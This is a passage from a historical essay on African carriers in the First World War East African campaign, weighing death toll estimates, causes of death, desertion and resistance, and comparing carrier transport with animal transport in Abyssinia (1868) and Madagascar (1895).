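Soon after the war, official totals ranged from 40,000 to 50,000 dead followers. The tables in Watkins's 1919 report add up to 40,998 deaths among 406,914 East African recruits. He had no figures for several forces, including Northey's carriers and most of Uganda's, and he knew that some of the people he listed as "deserted and missing" had died. He still thought a death rate of 10 per cent was "approximately right".

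The army's classification of missing carriers was a problem. The army normally presumed a missing man dead after a time, but so many carriers deserted that the labour corps presumed a missing carrier had deserted unless somebody could prove he had died.

Fendall (1921), in *The East African Force 1915-1919*, recalls that some carriers confused the records further by exchanging identity discs, or by taking a dead man's disc if they thought it would bring them more pay. The dead man would then appear in the books as alive, and the living one as missing. Fendall was a brigadier-general who served in the campaign, but he wrote mostly from memory.

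### Hodges's 94,725

In 1978 Hodges nearly doubled the official total. His table has 94,725 dead followers, made up of about 52,000 recorded deaths and 42,476 people "missing, presumed dead". Adding the roughly 6,000 dead soldiers in the same table brings the total to just over 100,000. His summary appears to put the dead followers alone at over 100,000 and the dead soldiers at over 10,000, both higher than the figures in his table.

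Later writers often repeated these totals without checking them. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports at least 95,000 porter deaths, and the Africa Research Institute gives an "official" toll of more than 105,000 soldiers and carriers.

Hay and Burke traced the figure of 42,476 to Kenyan government papers about unclaimed pay, which grouped carriers reported dead with deserters and the missing. Hodges counted them all as dead. He may also have counted some deaths twice, since officials had already reported some of these carriers dead.

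Hay and Burke complain that he never explained this step, but his article contains a possible reason. He writes that officials presumed that all missing carriers from the East Africa Protectorate were dead. A 1916 ordinance did presume missing men dead, and the labour corps was still objecting to it in January 1918. But this would not justify counting known deserters as dead. The presumption would also be unreliable for German East Africa, which accounts for 27,535 of the 42,476, because many deserters there were close to home.

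### Hay and Burke's estimate

Hay and Burke started again from the recorded deaths. To Watkins's 40,998 they added 4,440 from Nyasaland, 2,600 from Northern Rhodesia and 2,892 from Ugandan units that he had left out. They then estimated how many of the deserted and missing had died, by assuming that these people died at the same rate as recruits whose fate was known:

deaths among the missing = missing × [recorded deaths ÷ (recruits − missing)]

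For the East Africa Protectorate, Watkins listed 179,189 recruits, of whom 27,794 had deserted or gone missing. Of the other 151,395 recruits, 25,891 died, or 17.1 per cent. If the missing died at the same rate, there were 4,753 more deaths. The same calculation for Uganda, German East Africa and Zanzibar brings the estimate to 19,312 deaths among 136,062 missing people.

| | Deaths |
|---|---:|
| Followers, recorded | 50,930 |
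| Soldiers, recorded | 5,125 |
| Deserted and missing followers, estimated | 19,312 |
| Influenza among followers, estimated | 9,621 |
| Other gaps in the followers' records, estimated | 3,297 |
| **Total** | **88,285** |

Hay and Burke's total is surprisingly close to Hodges's. They left out the West Africans and Seychellois, and without those groups Hodges's table has about 92,700 dead followers, fewer than 10,000 more than theirs. They rejected his presumed deaths but replaced most of them with their own estimates.

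The total depends heavily on what happened to the missing. It would fall to about 69,000 if all of them survived and rise to about 137,000 if half of them died. About three-quarters of the missing came from German East Africa, where Watkins believed most deserters got home. Someone who left after a few weeks also had less time to catch a disease in camp, so the formula may exaggerate deaths among the missing.

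It may do the opposite for carriers from the Protectorate, who often had hundreds of miles to walk. Watkins thought many of those who tried it died. In December 1919 Charles Bowring, the Protectorate's acting governor, assumed that 14,000 of its missing carriers were dead, nearly three times the number Hay and Burke's formula gives. Hay and Burke believe he used the figures for gun porters and made an arithmetic error. But his figure may be close, given how dangerous the journey was. Using it for the Protectorate alone would raise the overall total to about 97,500.

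The influenza estimate has a different problem, since its death rate comes from a modern estimate for the whole of Kenya. Hay and Burke added these deaths because Watkins's tables show no sign of the pandemic that reached East Africa in late 1918. They assumed that it killed 57.8 of every 1,000 carriers still in the field.

One of Watkins's charts shows influenza, but it has been dismissed as impossible. Read as weekly death rates, its figures would mean 944,462 deaths in 1917 and 7,893 in one week of November 1918, for which another of his charts shows about 150. However, the chart's title describes the figures as "deaths per cent per annum", so they are probably annual rates. Dividing by 52 gives about 18,000 deaths for 1917 and 152 for the November week, both believable.

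If this is right, about 120 of the roughly 150 deaths that Watkins showed for that week were from influenza. Hay and Burke add 3,735 influenza deaths for registered carriers in his corps, so some of these may already be in the recorded total. Removing all 3,735 would lower the estimate by only about 4 per cent.

Their estimates for small units are even rougher. They apply an average death rate from later in the war to the 3,576 Ugandans in the Carrier Corps of 1914, and suggest that 522 died. Hodges reports that 23 per cent of these men died within three months, which would be about 820.

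### Why 300,000 is too high

Totals of 300,000 or more come from figures for "wastage", a military term for everyone who left a force, whether they died, deserted, became too ill to work or went home at the end of their service. Planners used it because they had to replace them all. An army despatch in The Gazette describes officers gathering very large numbers of carriers before an offensive, partly because they expected high "wastage".

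Hay and Burke count 692,506 carrier enlistments, excluding casual labour. A death toll of 300,000 would be 43 per cent of that total, a higher share than in any contingent with a recorded death rate.

The official figures leave out carriers who died after discharge. Wallis, Uganda's acting governor, said that 32 per cent of the Ugandan carriers of 1914 died, counting deaths after they got home, compared with the official 23 per cent. Charles Dundas, an official in occupied German East Africa, wrote in 1917 of the "human wrecks" he had seen returning and was convinced that many died. Nobody counted these deaths for the campaign as a whole, so even an accurate total of deaths in service would understate how many carriers the campaign killed.

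### What they died of

*Deaths and Statistics* (Hay and Burke, 2026) examines the deaths of 3,422 carriers named in surviving records. Disease killed 3,066, enemy action 56, accidents 14, and a snake bite one. The records give no cause for the other 285.

Dysentery was the most common cause of death, with 1,082 deaths, followed by diarrhoea with 511, pneumonia with 502 and malaria with 365. Bowel diseases account for about half the deaths with a known cause. Among soldiers of the King's African Rifles, Britain's main African regiment in the region, dysentery caused only 7 per cent of the 2,349 deaths on surviving casualty cards, while pneumonia caused 24 per cent and enemy action 17 per cent. Soldiers and carriers served in the same country, so the climate cannot explain why so many more carriers died of dysentery. Contaminated food and poor sanitation, which medical officers blamed at the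 time, are more likely reasons.

The sample covers only about 4 per cent of the carriers who died, and it is not random, because the names come from whichever lists survived. Most of the deaths from disease on these lists took place in hospitals. Carriers who collapsed on remote paths were less likely to be listed, so the sample may understate deaths from exhaustion, hunger or violence.

It also says little about malnutrition. 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition Africa* ranks malnutrition third among causes of death for soldiers and carriers in Africa, after malaria and dysentery, but includes cases where hunger made an infection worse. A doctor would normally have recorded the infection as the cause of such a death.

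The main causes of death seem to have changed during the war. Three lists from 1914–15 give causes of death for 151 carriers, and dysentery killed 82 of them, more than half. In May 1918 the war minister Macpherson told parliament that pneumonia was causing 27 per cent of carriers' deaths and dysentery 19 per cent (Hansard 1918). Better food and sanitation could explain the change. But there are only three early lists, all from the papers of one province, and doctors may not have distinguished dysentery from diarrhoea in the same way throughout the war.

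### Why the death rates differed

| Where the carriers came from | Recorded deaths, Hodges | With estimated deaths, Hay and Burke |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nyasaland | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| Northern Rhodesia | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| Portuguese East Africa | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| German East Africa | 6.5% | 13.4% (with Zanzibar) |
| Uganda | 6.7% | 8.5% |
| East Africa Protectorate | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Sierra Leone | 16.1% | not included |
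| Nigeria | 20.4% | not included |
| Seychelles | 28.6% | not included |

Part of the variation in death rates comes from how officials kept count. Nyasaland's rate of 2.3 per cent is based on a total that includes more than 56,000 engagements of only a few days. Without them, the recorded rate is 3.2 per cent, and it would be higher if officials had counted each person only once. The rate for German East Africa looks low because more than half the recruits deserted or went missing, and most deaths among them went unrecorded.

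Nyasaland's records are the best test of how distance and length of service affected death rates, because they separate people from the same territory by the work they did. Among first-line carriers, 3,487 died, or 8 per cent, compared with 953, or 1 per cent, of those who worked on the supply lines and roads. First-line carriers served for a year and those on the supply lines for six months, so length of service would explain a doubling of the death rate, but the rate was eight times higher. The rest of the difference probably came from following the troops far from home, with worse food and shelter. A group from Fort Jameson in Northern Rhodesia, which worked alongside the Nyasaland forces in 1916, had almost the same rate as Nyasaland's first line, with 983 of its 12,427 carriers dead or missing.

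Being close to the fighting was not in itself the main danger. Fendall guessed that gun porters and stretcher bearers were more likely to get home fit than ordinary carriers, because their units looked after them. Hodges's figures give some support to this. Among recruits from the Protectorate, about 12 per cent of gun porters and medical staff are recorded as having died, against nearly 15 per cent of carriers. In German East Africa the figures are about 5 and 6.5 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, since the group with gun porters also includes hospital workers who may never have gone near the front.

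After Smuts's advance in 1916, carriers from the Protectorate were at a disadvantage because they served for long periods, far from home, in increasingly unhealthy country. The West Africans were even further from home, and some were also close to the heaviest fighting. Hodges does not explain the Seychelles rate, but only 776 carriers came from there, so one bad outbreak could have raised it a great deal.

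Two Ugandan corps that disbanded in December 1916 also had very different death rates. The Uganda Transport Corps recorded 1,267 deaths among 38,310 carriers, or 3.3 per cent. The much smaller corps that worked for the Belgians recorded 789 deaths, or 9.4 per cent, and another 402 men went missing. Belgian service was more dangerous for these men, but the figures do not show whether distance, food or treatment was the reason.

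**Diet.** British officials knew years before 1914 that Ugandan porters fell ill when their diet changed, especially the Ganda and Soga, who lived mainly on fresh plantains. In 1899 a large caravan brought Indian troops down from Uganda, and as many as 75 per cent of its porters may have died. The figure comes from the memoirs of Hobley, the coast official, and Hodges treats it with caution. The deaths in the Carrier Corps of 1914 confirmed the officials' fears.

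For this reason the mass levy of 1917 took only grain-eaters from Uganda. Even so, 11 per cent of the Ugandans in Watkins's records died (1,315 people), although none of those in the levy can have served for more than a year. Choosing carriers by diet may have helped, but service far from home was still dangerous.

Undercooked food also made carriers ill. Fendall explains that women did the cooking in most villages, and that a tired carrier often ate his maize meal half raw. He could do this for a few weeks without much harm, but then he fell ill. The army imported finer meal from South Africa because it cooked faster, and Fendall thought the carriers' health improved. Watkins's staff, however, found that even first-rate South African maize was impossible to cook properly in the field, and that rice was the only solution.

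Mende carriers from Sierra Leone, who normally ate rice, received maize on the Rufiji River and refused to eat it. In the earlier Cameroon campaign, the official ration was 1,741 calories a day for a carrier and 2,702 for a soldier, even though carrying was hard physical work.

Supplying even the official ration was hardest in the rains, when carriers also had the most work. Fendall describes advanced bases that received only half rations for everyone beyond them, including the carriers who took the food forward. He admits these carriers should have been getting extra.

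**Climate and rain.** Medical officers believed that moving people into unfamiliar climates contributed to their deaths. Carriers from the highlands, who had little previous exposure to malaria, caught it on the coast, while people from the lowlands died of pneumonia in the hills. The climate explanation is plausible for malaria, but wet clothes, crowded camps and hunger could have mattered at least as much as altitude for pneumonia. Watkins blamed the many deaths of mid-1917 on campaigning in the rainy season, stretched supply lines and a lack of doctors.

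**Medical care.** At first the army planned for too few sick carriers, because it presumed that Africans were more or less immune to tropical diseases. Fendall writes that the number of sick then rose almost suddenly, and far faster than the number of carriers. By the end of October 1917 there were fewer than 13,000 hospital beds for carriers, most of them too far from the front to help those who fell ill there. The number of beds eventually passed 15,000, which Fendall considered "none too many".

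Some hospitals were dangerous. The carrier hospital outside Dar es Salaam began as brushwood shelters, but disease-carrying ticks infested them and the army had to build huts with concrete floors. To find more staff, the army trained young men from Ugandan mission schools as orderlies. In Nyasaland, where only the missions had run hospitals before, the government built its first hospitals to treat carriers. Messac describes them as threadbare in *Drugs for the tengatenga*.

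In public, officials made the carriers' situation sound better than they knew it to be. An army despatch in The Gazette called the medical arrangements for carriers "most carefully considered and well carried out". In May 1918 an MP named Molteno asked Macpherson about a hospital with 600 patients and no doctor, and about a place where 20 carriers were dying every day. Macpherson replied that such a death rate was impossible, since only 118 carriers a week were dying in the whole force, and that carriers were "as well looked after as the troops".

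His average did not rule out a worse period shortly before. If Watkins's chart shows annual rates, about 350 carriers a week died in 1917. The army had also sent Surgeon-General William Pike to inspect the medical services, in December 1917 and January 1918 according to Away from the Western Front (2017), a British history project. Pike's report reached London in May. Hansard (1918) records that in August Macpherson confirmed it had revealed a very serious state of affairs, but would not publish it. A year after the report arrived, Churchill told parliament that he knew of no inquiry into the number of carriers' deaths.

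**Treatment by officers.** Major Lyon, who commanded Igbo carriers from Nigeria, accused officers of the Nigerian Brigade of treating them callously. Hodges thinks this may partly explain why so many West Africans died. But Lyon was in a dispute with these officers, and his carriers were also far from home and close to heavy fighting.

The Kikuyu Mission Volunteers seem to show that better treatment could save lives. This separate unit served through the worst months for carriers from the Protectorate, yet several accounts say its members died at a much lower rate than the rest of the corps. Their shorter service must have helped, though, and as volunteers they may have been healthier than the men whom chiefs sent in 1917. Hay and Burke do not give the unit's death rate, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to how the volunteers were managed.

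Officers also noticed carriers who seemed to die of despair. Watkins wrote of sick men "dying without a struggle" because they did not believe they would ever be well enough to go home, and he set up breweries to improve their diet and spirits. Many of these men probably had undiagnosed infections or malnutrition, but their hopelessness was understandable because the army could not tell them when they would be released.

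### The unnamed dead

Britain set up the Imperial War Graves Commission in 1917 and promised equal treatment for all the empire's dead. But in East Africa the commission commemorated almost all the African dead with memorials in Nairobi, Mombasa and Dar es Salaam that carry no names. When the commission asked the Colonial Office for lists in 1927, the office replied that it had none and did not think any existed, even in East Africa.

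This was wrong. Watkins's staff had printed at least 38 of their death lists and sent them to provincial officials. Hay and Burke have found only three, in the Kenya National Archives, which contain 273 names previously unknown to historians. They found many more names in British war diaries, medal rolls and casualty returns. One return, from March 1917, lists Jumapili, who died of dysentery on 20 February, and Salim, who died of diarrhoea two days later.

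Before this search began, the commission, now the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, had named 25 of the labour corps' dead, 23 of them British officers. It has since added the 3,422 carriers to its public database, but on Hay and Burke's estimate, nearly 80,000 of the dead carriers and other followers are still unnamed. Nairobi, Mombasa and Dar es Salaam have districts called Kariakor, which Nation's *The feet and arms of WW1* explains is the Swahili form of "Carrier Corps".

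## How did carriers resist, and what did carrying do to their communities?

Some of the carriers the army listed as missing had died, but many had deserted, and many other people avoided serving at all. Few of them fought the recruiters. In East and Central Africa in 1914–18, those who refused usually fled into the bush, to a settler's farm, across a border or back home.

Some people were glad of the work at first. Fikizolo Jere, a veteran from the Ngoni people of what is now eastern Zambia, told Yorke in 1980 that men in his village were happy because they were going to be paid. Early journeys were fairly short and followed established routes. Yorke dates the general turn against carrying to May 1916, when Northey's offensive began to take carriers far into German territory, but people in some districts were already hiding in 1915.

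### Hiding and flight

In September 1915 a magistrate named Taggart toured the Mumbwa district, in central Northern Rhodesia, looking for carriers. At one village he saw only women. One chief said that his cattle were sick, his people ignored him and he knew nobody who could serve as a messenger. Taggart eventually found 214 men, with almost no help from the chiefs. A year later an official named Simey tried to collect taxes and carriers on the same tour. He got almost no tax because most of the men in every village had fled, and the chiefs hid their whereabouts. Gewald found these accounts in the district notebook, where officials had little reason to exaggerate their failures.

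Hiding worked because there were few officials and they soon had to move on. Many people had huts at outlying gardens where they could wait, though recruiters learned to search these. Missionaries at Chilubula wrote in March 1916 that villagers ran from the government's messengers "as from a lion". Hodges cites an official in the East Africa Protectorate who reported "whole locations" fleeing into the bush in the Kitui district. Page's *Malawians in the Great War and After, 1914-1925* (1977) links some evasion in Nyasaland to the *nyau*, the masked dance societies of the Chewa people.

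A man who hid could put his family in danger. In July 1916 Goodall, who ran the canoe route through the Bangweulu swamps, ordered his messengers and overseers to arrest the wives of men who had fled. The men who carried out the order raped and tortured some of the women. After an inquiry, one of these men received 24 lashes and six months' hard labour, and a second man received three months in prison. Goodall received a severe reprimand. Compensation was five shillings, about two weeks' pay for a carrier, for women whom his men had imprisoned, starved and ill-treated, and for the husbands of those they had raped.

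People who wanted to stay away for longer needed somewhere to live and work. In the East Africa Protectorate they could become squatters in the Rift Valley, working for a white farmer in return for the use of land. Hodges writes that recruiters could not reach them there. Settlers had worried about losing labour to the army, but they gained workers who were trying to escape conscription. Around Fort Jameson, in the east of Northern Rhodesia, a farm worker could spread about 30 days' work over several months, which extended his protection from recruiters.

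Others crossed into the Belgian Congo or Southern Rhodesia to work in the mines, which were dangerous but paid better. In 1916 Northern Rhodesia stopped labour agents from recruiting for these mines, but people could still go on their own. Some men worked at salt pans or missions. Five from the mission village at Chilonga enlisted as soldiers to avoid carrying, since soldiers had better pay and conditions.

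Open defiance was riskier and seems to have been less common. In February 1916, a man in the swamps stabbed a messenger in the arm rather than march. In 1917, the Duruma, near the Kenyan coast, opposed recruitment strongly enough that officials opened a file on it, which *Carrier Corps Recruitment in the British East Africa Protectorate 1914–1918* cites.

### Desertion on the march

Carriers could leave most easily before they had gone far. In 1914–15 officials in South Kavirondo, near Lake Victoria, complained of "incessant desertions" by men they had sent to the military camp. On the Northern Rhodesian border, C. Boyd-Cunningham, who commanded a settler unit, expected every carrier to run into the long grass at the first shot and leave a mile of ration and ammunition boxes on the path. He suggested sending armed messengers with the convoys, but others ridiculed the idea because they thought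 nothing would stop carriers from bolting under fire. When five carriers died in a skirmish in May 1915, the border commander feared that the rest would refuse to go out again, adding that "one cannot blame the poor devils".

Hodges reports that desertion from the main British force peaked during offensives, first around Moshi in 1916 and then on the drive south from the Central Railway. Carriers had most reason to escape then, but each advance also took those from the East Africa Protectorate farther from home. To get back, they had to find food across hundreds of miles of country that armies had already stripped, often without knowing the local language, and the attempt could kill them. Carriers recruited in German East Africa, who were often close to home, deserted in far greater numbers.

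Hodges thinks the army chose its carrier police from men it already employed. A list from the Protectorate records 1,500 of these police. Even if all had served at once in mid-1917, each would have had more than 40 of the Protectorate's carriers to watch. Distance probably did more than the police to keep carriers with the columns.

Guards could also make matters worse. Theodore Williams, a Northern Rhodesian official, took charge of some carriers working for the Belgians in 1915 and replaced about a hundred soldiers with one messenger. He wrote that complaints of beatings stopped on the last day that soldiers walked with the carriers. Williams disliked the Belgians and was praising his own work, but his account suggests that the soldiers caused some of the trouble.

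### Broken contracts in Northern Rhodesia

The British South Africa Company, a private firm, governed Northern Rhodesia under a royal charter. Its officials recorded 42,528 carrier engagements in the first eight months of the war, 107,381 in the following year and 162,982 in the year to March 1917, a total of 312,891.

Most engagements were short. In the Awemba district, around Kasama, 27,291 of the 43,933 engagements in 1916–17 lasted a month or less, and only 1,177 lasted six months. The district had about 25,000 taxable men, so many of them were called away repeatedly. First-line carriers, by contrast, signed on for six months, but most were away for nine or ten because they lived so far from where they enlisted, and some columns kept them even longer.

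In October 1916 Colonel Murray, one of Northey's commanders, complained that civil officials were paying off deserters and letting them go home. He claimed that the carriers had agreed to serve until the end of the war, and wanted the officials to arrest the deserters and send them back for court martial. C. R. B. Draper, the district commissioner on the border, replied that the carriers had not agreed to this. He gave five examples of men who had enlisted for two or three months and whom the column had taken along. Some "deserters" had reported to their local government post, believing that their time was up, and officials there had punished them. Draper quoted the carriers as telling him "we have finished our time, are tired, and must make gardens".

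In December, 70 more carriers left Murray's column, and then another 250 did. Northey insisted that anyone without a release certificate was a deserter, whatever his contract said. Draper obeyed, but recorded that he thought his own action "legally wrong". He warned that people expected officials to keep their word, and that the government could not do without their trust.

The dispute reached London in April 1917. The Colonial Office told the War Office that officers should keep to the contracts as strictly as possible. But it accepted Northey's view that carriers must stay until others relieved them, so in practice the army could go on breaking the contracts.

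### Why the columns kept moving

Desertions like these hurt Murray's column, but the army could replace the people it lost. Northey asked for 2,000 new carriers in November 1916. Wallace supplied them, plus 300 to replace the sick, and then sent another 50 a month. When the north-east ran short of men, he looked for a thousand in the western districts. The main British force did much the same on a larger scale when it turned from the East Africa Protectorate to German East Africa for carriers.

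On the Gold Coast in January 1874, whole communities of carriers left a single road within days. In 1914–18 people usually slipped away in smaller groups, at different times and from many places. They spoke different languages and had no common organisation. If one man hid, the chief still had a quota to fill, so the recruiters often took a neighbour instead. Officers could also make up a shortage by keeping the remaining carriers longer.

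Refusal still delayed the armies and deprived them of supplies. In March 1915 the army could not find local carriers at Saisi, a border post, because of desertion, and it could not get food either. Carriers and paddlers also stole from loads and depots. Yorke treats this theft as a form of protest, though much of it was probably due to hunger. Resistance may have affected recruitment most by making officials fear that people who were now running away would one day fight.

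### Fear of a rising

In January 1915 John Chilembwe, a Baptist minister, led a rising in Nyasaland, which the British quickly crushed. Page describes it as organised opposition to wartime recruitment and argues that its failure left people to evade recruitment individually. But Yorke says that grievances about the war only "partly" inspired it.

The timing supports Yorke's wording. Nyasaland recruited 72,327 carriers up to 1916–17 and 123,325 in 1917–18, so most of the carrying came long after the rising. Older grievances were already severe. People living on European estates usually owed a month's work a year as rent, and most worked another month to pay their tax. The Chewa called this *thangata*, a word that had once meant help exchanged between chiefs and their people. Before the war, many people also expected the world to change soon, suddenly and violently. War service added a new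 danger to these demands, but we cannot tell from the rising how people would have reacted to carrying alone.

Malawians later called the conflict "the war of thangata". A farmer whose family memories Messac recorded also made little distinction between forced farm work, carrying for the army and carrying officials in hammocks: "They were always carrying the colonists."

The link with conscription was closer in the Makombe rising, which broke out in neighbouring Portuguese East Africa in 1917. The company's directors blamed it on the Portuguese seizing people for military service. Wallace warned the directors that his officials had to make sure people's patience did not run out before the supply of men did.

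By the time the mass levy ended in August 1917, the East Africa Protectorate was running out of fit men and there was a risk of revolt. An official in the Kikuyu district wrote that "any spark might have caused a dangerous outbreak" and that the headmen were afraid. The shortage of men is better documented than the risk of revolt, but it is hard to say which weighed more in the government's decision to end the levy. The two were also connected, because recruiters needed more force to get each man as fewer were left.

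### Hunger and work at home

In the north-east of Northern Rhodesia, many people grew their food by a method called *chitemene*. They cut branches, piled and burned them, and planted in the ash. Men did most of the cutting, which had to happen in the dry season, when the army most wanted carriers. In April 1916 Williams had to find 250 men for the troops immediately. He wrote to his father that the men would miss the tree-cutting and had no time to make the arrangements they would have made before leaving for the mines.

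According to Wallace's returns, carrying and other war work in 1916–17 took the equivalent of about 16,500 men from the north-east for the whole year, and officials estimated that nearly 40,000 more were in civilian jobs. Together these come to 47 per cent of the taxable men, and Wallace had found that cultivation suffered when a third were away. The share actually away was probably lower than 47 per cent, because the two groups overlapped and some civilian jobs may have been short or close to home.

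The army was also buying the food that was left. By March 1916 people around Abercorn had sold so much grain that they were starving, and the government had to feed them from its stores. On the road to Fife, another border post, conditions were close to famine that January and February. Officials got carriers moving again only by giving them a sixth of the flour they were supposed to deliver. Hungry carriers on the long route from the west broke away to raid unripe maize.

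War was only one cause of hunger. In July 1916 Wallace reported famine in the south of the territory, where crops had failed, and said some people in the Zambezi valley went hungry every year. Under his relief plan, people would have to pay for grain in cash or labour or go into debt. Where possible, he wanted men from the famine areas to work as war carriers, with the cost of their families' food taken from their wages. Gewald believes that by 1918 most people in Northern Rhodesia depended on the administration to survive. That is difficult to establish for the whole territory, but in the hungriest districts refusing to carry could now mean going without food.

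Much of the extra work fell on women. In villages empty of men, officials regularly found women with the old and the sick, and the gardens still had to be tended. Women also carried loads. In November 1915 a magistrate told Ngoni chiefs that Bemba women had had to carry that year, though they had never done such work before. Leah Nyamuiru Karuga, a Kikuyu woman whom Hodges interviewed in 1969, recalled what the mass levy was like for those who stayed: "we were left weeping, mourning."

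Many returning carriers needed care. Missionaries at the military hospital in Fife admitted 1,317 sick carriers in the first half of 1918, and had buried 700 since the start of the war. In the East Africa Protectorate, John Ainsworth, who had run the mass levy, set up convalescent camps, but famine and then influenza overtook the relief work. Returning carriers also brought influenza to the Mwinilunga district of Northern Rhodesia, where nearly 500 people were reported dead in five months, but at Mkushi it arrived with the mailman from the railway.

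### Did the Armistice save Northern Rhodesia?

By October 1917 Wallace wanted to offer people incentives as well as threats. He asked London for higher wages for anyone called up a third or fourth time, compensation for lost cattle and burned villages, and thousands of hoes to help people farm again after the war. The price of soap had quadrupled, and the price of salt had at least tripled. The War Office and the Treasury refused to pay. In late September 1918 the Colonial Office, fearing a rebellion, banned the compulsory recruitment of carriers.

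Yorke regards this ban as suspending Northern Rhodesia's part in the war effort. It still allowed volunteers, but the war ended about seven weeks later, too soon to find out how many would come forward. Before the war ended, a German force under General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck invaded, and officials abandoned several posts, including the main depot at Kasama. On 6 November Wallace telegraphed that influenza had left him with no troops to send if the Germans came further south. News of the Armistice arrived a week later. Yorke argues that only the Armistice saved the colonial state from total collapse, and says that Wallace acknowledged this.

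Gewald thinks almost the opposite, that colonial rule had existed mostly on paper before 1914 and the war made it real. War Office money paid for labour and food, and the administration won over chiefs with payments, promises and jobs for their sons. At Chinsali a chief earned a shilling for every ten men he recruited.

But officials who controlled the chiefs did not always control their people. Some Ila chiefs had to pay men with their own money to serve as carriers. In late 1917 someone wrote anonymously to Mpeseni, the paramount chief of the Ngoni, calling him a Judas who had sold his people for money and telling him that the blood of the dead would cry out. Officials took the letter so seriously that they asked detectives in Southern Rhodesia to help trace the writer.

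The clearest challenge came from Watch Tower, a movement of African preachers who drew on the teachings of the American group now known as Jehovah's Witnesses. They expected God to end European rule. One preacher, Hanoc Sindano, spoke of those "who over burden us with loads, and beat us like slaves", and said they would be slaves in turn. He rejected the authority of chiefs as well as Europeans. Sindano had reached the border district in 1917, and a magistrate released him in September 1918 because the movement did not seem serious. After the invasion and the influenza, his message must have sounded much more believable.

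In December Draper tried to arrest some of the preachers, but a hymn-singing crowd stopped him. Most of the crowd were young men of what he called the "military porter class". Draper asked for at least 100 police and a machine gun. With these reinforcements he arrested about a hundred followers without a fight, and the government put them on trial in early 1919.

The Armistice certainly helped the administration by removing the Germans and freeing men to deal with Watch Tower. Without it, the government might have lost the north-east for a time, but it is much less certain that it would have collapsed entirely. Von Lettow-Vorbeck surrendered with 150 Europeans and 1,165 African soldiers, enough to overrun weakly held posts but hardly enough to occupy the country. There was looting when officials fled, but no general rising, though influenza may have left people too ill to attempt one. The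 burden of carrying was also uneven. Williams, by then in the north-west, wrote in 1919 that volunteers had met the demand there, and that people there would have revolted if asked for a quarter of what the north-east had given.

### The unpaid wages

The Northern Rhodesian government paid £2, about four months' wages for an ordinary carrier, to the relatives of a carrier who died. In the East Africa Protectorate, the families of missing men usually got neither wages nor compensation at first. The Colonial Office, the War Office, the Treasury and the colonial governments argued for years over what became known as the porters' claim. In 1934 the Kenya Land Commission, an official inquiry, recommended an award. Britain eventually paid some compensation, but Hodges reports that it went only to tribal authorities in Kenya, not to the carriers' families.

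## How far did conquest depend on carriers?

Nobody disputes that the conquering armies used carriers. Conquest depended on carriers in a stronger sense if no other transport was available at a price governments would pay, or if conquest would have failed without them. The campaigns in Abyssinia (now Ethiopia), Madagascar and the Sudan help to test these two possibilities, because the invaders there relied mainly on animals, wagons or a railway.

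### Abyssinia, 1868

In 1867 Britain decided to send an army from India to free the British consul and other Europeans held hostage by Emperor Tewodros II of Ethiopia. Tewodros's fortress, Magdala, was about 400 miles inland, across mountains. According to the National Army Museum's *Abyssinia Expedition*, the army shipped 13,000 soldiers and 40,000 animals, with 44 elephants to pull the heavy guns. Buyers found mules in Spain, Italy and Asia Minor and camels in Egypt and Arabia, as Featherstone recounts in *Colonial Small Wars* (1973).

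FIBIS's *Abyssinian Campaign*, a page by a family history society, lists 11,155 mules, 7,365 camels and 6,922 pack bullocks in the transport train. Ponies, donkeys and draught bullocks brought the total to about 28,800 animals, more than two for every soldier. The army also built piers, a road into the highlands and a railway from the port. The museum gives the railway's length as 20 miles, while Military History Matters gives it as about 10 kilometres. Even 20 miles was only a twentieth of the way to Magdala. According to a despatch in The Gazette, a British infantry regiment worked on the railway and other projects until 19 March, less than four weeks before the fortress fell.

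The animals needed many people to handle them. Lieutenant-Colonel Warden, in *Report on the Transport Train, Abyssinian E.F*, complains that most of his first muleteers were "the off-scouring of the Bombay streets". Mules landed in hundreds without equipment, and an immense number died from lack of water, forage and care. In the part of the report printed in The Gazette, he writes that the army sent home 2,100 muleteers recruited through Suez and brought in some 5,000 men from the Punjab. The army had planned on one man for every three animals, but on the advance to Magdala there was one man for each mule. The transport train ended up with 12,000 followers, almost as many as the army had soldiers.

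Captain Hand, who ran the transport in the highlands, had 7,690 animals on 1 May, and a quarter of them were sick. In his *Report upon the Highland Transport Service*, published in The London Gazette, he blamed hard work at high altitude, exposure, poor food, bad saddles and careless loading. None of these causes resembles nagana. Better saddles and more fodder could have kept many of these mules alive, but would not have saved the 600 oxen that died on the road to Abercorn. Hand could also replace his losses locally, and bought 2,720 animals in the highlands in about two months.

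The government had asked parliament for £3 million, but the expedition cost nearly three times that. In March 1869 the Chancellor of the Exchequer gave a rough breakdown, printed in Hansard's *Supply*. Ships cost £4,232,000, animals and forage £1,400,000, and land transport, including the railway, £1,345,000. One MP complained that officers who knew no Spanish had gone to Barcelona to buy mules.

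Carriers might not have been cheaper than animals for the Abyssinian expedition, which spent £2.7 million on animals and land transport. The Asante expedition of 1895–96 had an average of 9,640 carriers for about 2,000 people on a 145-mile road. If the number of carriers rose in proportion to the size of the army and the distance, the Abyssinian expedition would have needed about 170,000. At the Gold Coast rate of a shilling and threepence a day, their pay and food money would have reached £2.7 million in about eight and a half months, roughly as long as the expedition was in the country. The comparison is crude, especially since only about 4,000 soldiers got close to Magdala, but it suggests that much of the saving from using carriers elsewhere came from paying them very little.

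The expedition also had an easier task than most conquering armies. It had to reach one fortress and leave before the June rains, and Britain never intended to keep the country. *The Expedition to Abyssinia, 1867–1868* (Miller, 2021) notes that the campaign was unusual for its time because it was not fought over territory. The campaign showed that a European army could reach an inland stronghold with animal transport, but not that it could supply a garrison there for years.

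### Madagascar, 1895

France invaded Madagascar in 1895 to take Tananarive (now Antananarivo), the inland capital of the Merina kingdom. The planners chose wagons, which needed a road. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the force eventually had almost 15,000 fighting men and 7,000 porters, some of whom probably led mules. Critics thought the force was much too heavy. They wanted 5,000 soldiers with 8,000 mules and porters, and no wagons or heavy artillery.

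General Duchesne's men built the road and its bridges through malarial lowlands, and the work nearly ruined the campaign. A cable in the Evening Post's *The French Expedition to Madagascar* reported on 20 August that 4,000 troops were down with fever. Five weeks later, a cable in the Feilding Star's *The French in Madagascar* reported forty deaths a day at the port of Majunga. The mule drivers probably received even less care than the soldiers. A witness quoted by Weapons and Warfare said the hospitals turned them away, claiming to have no room. A Foreign Legion lieutenant saw one driver who looked no older than ten.

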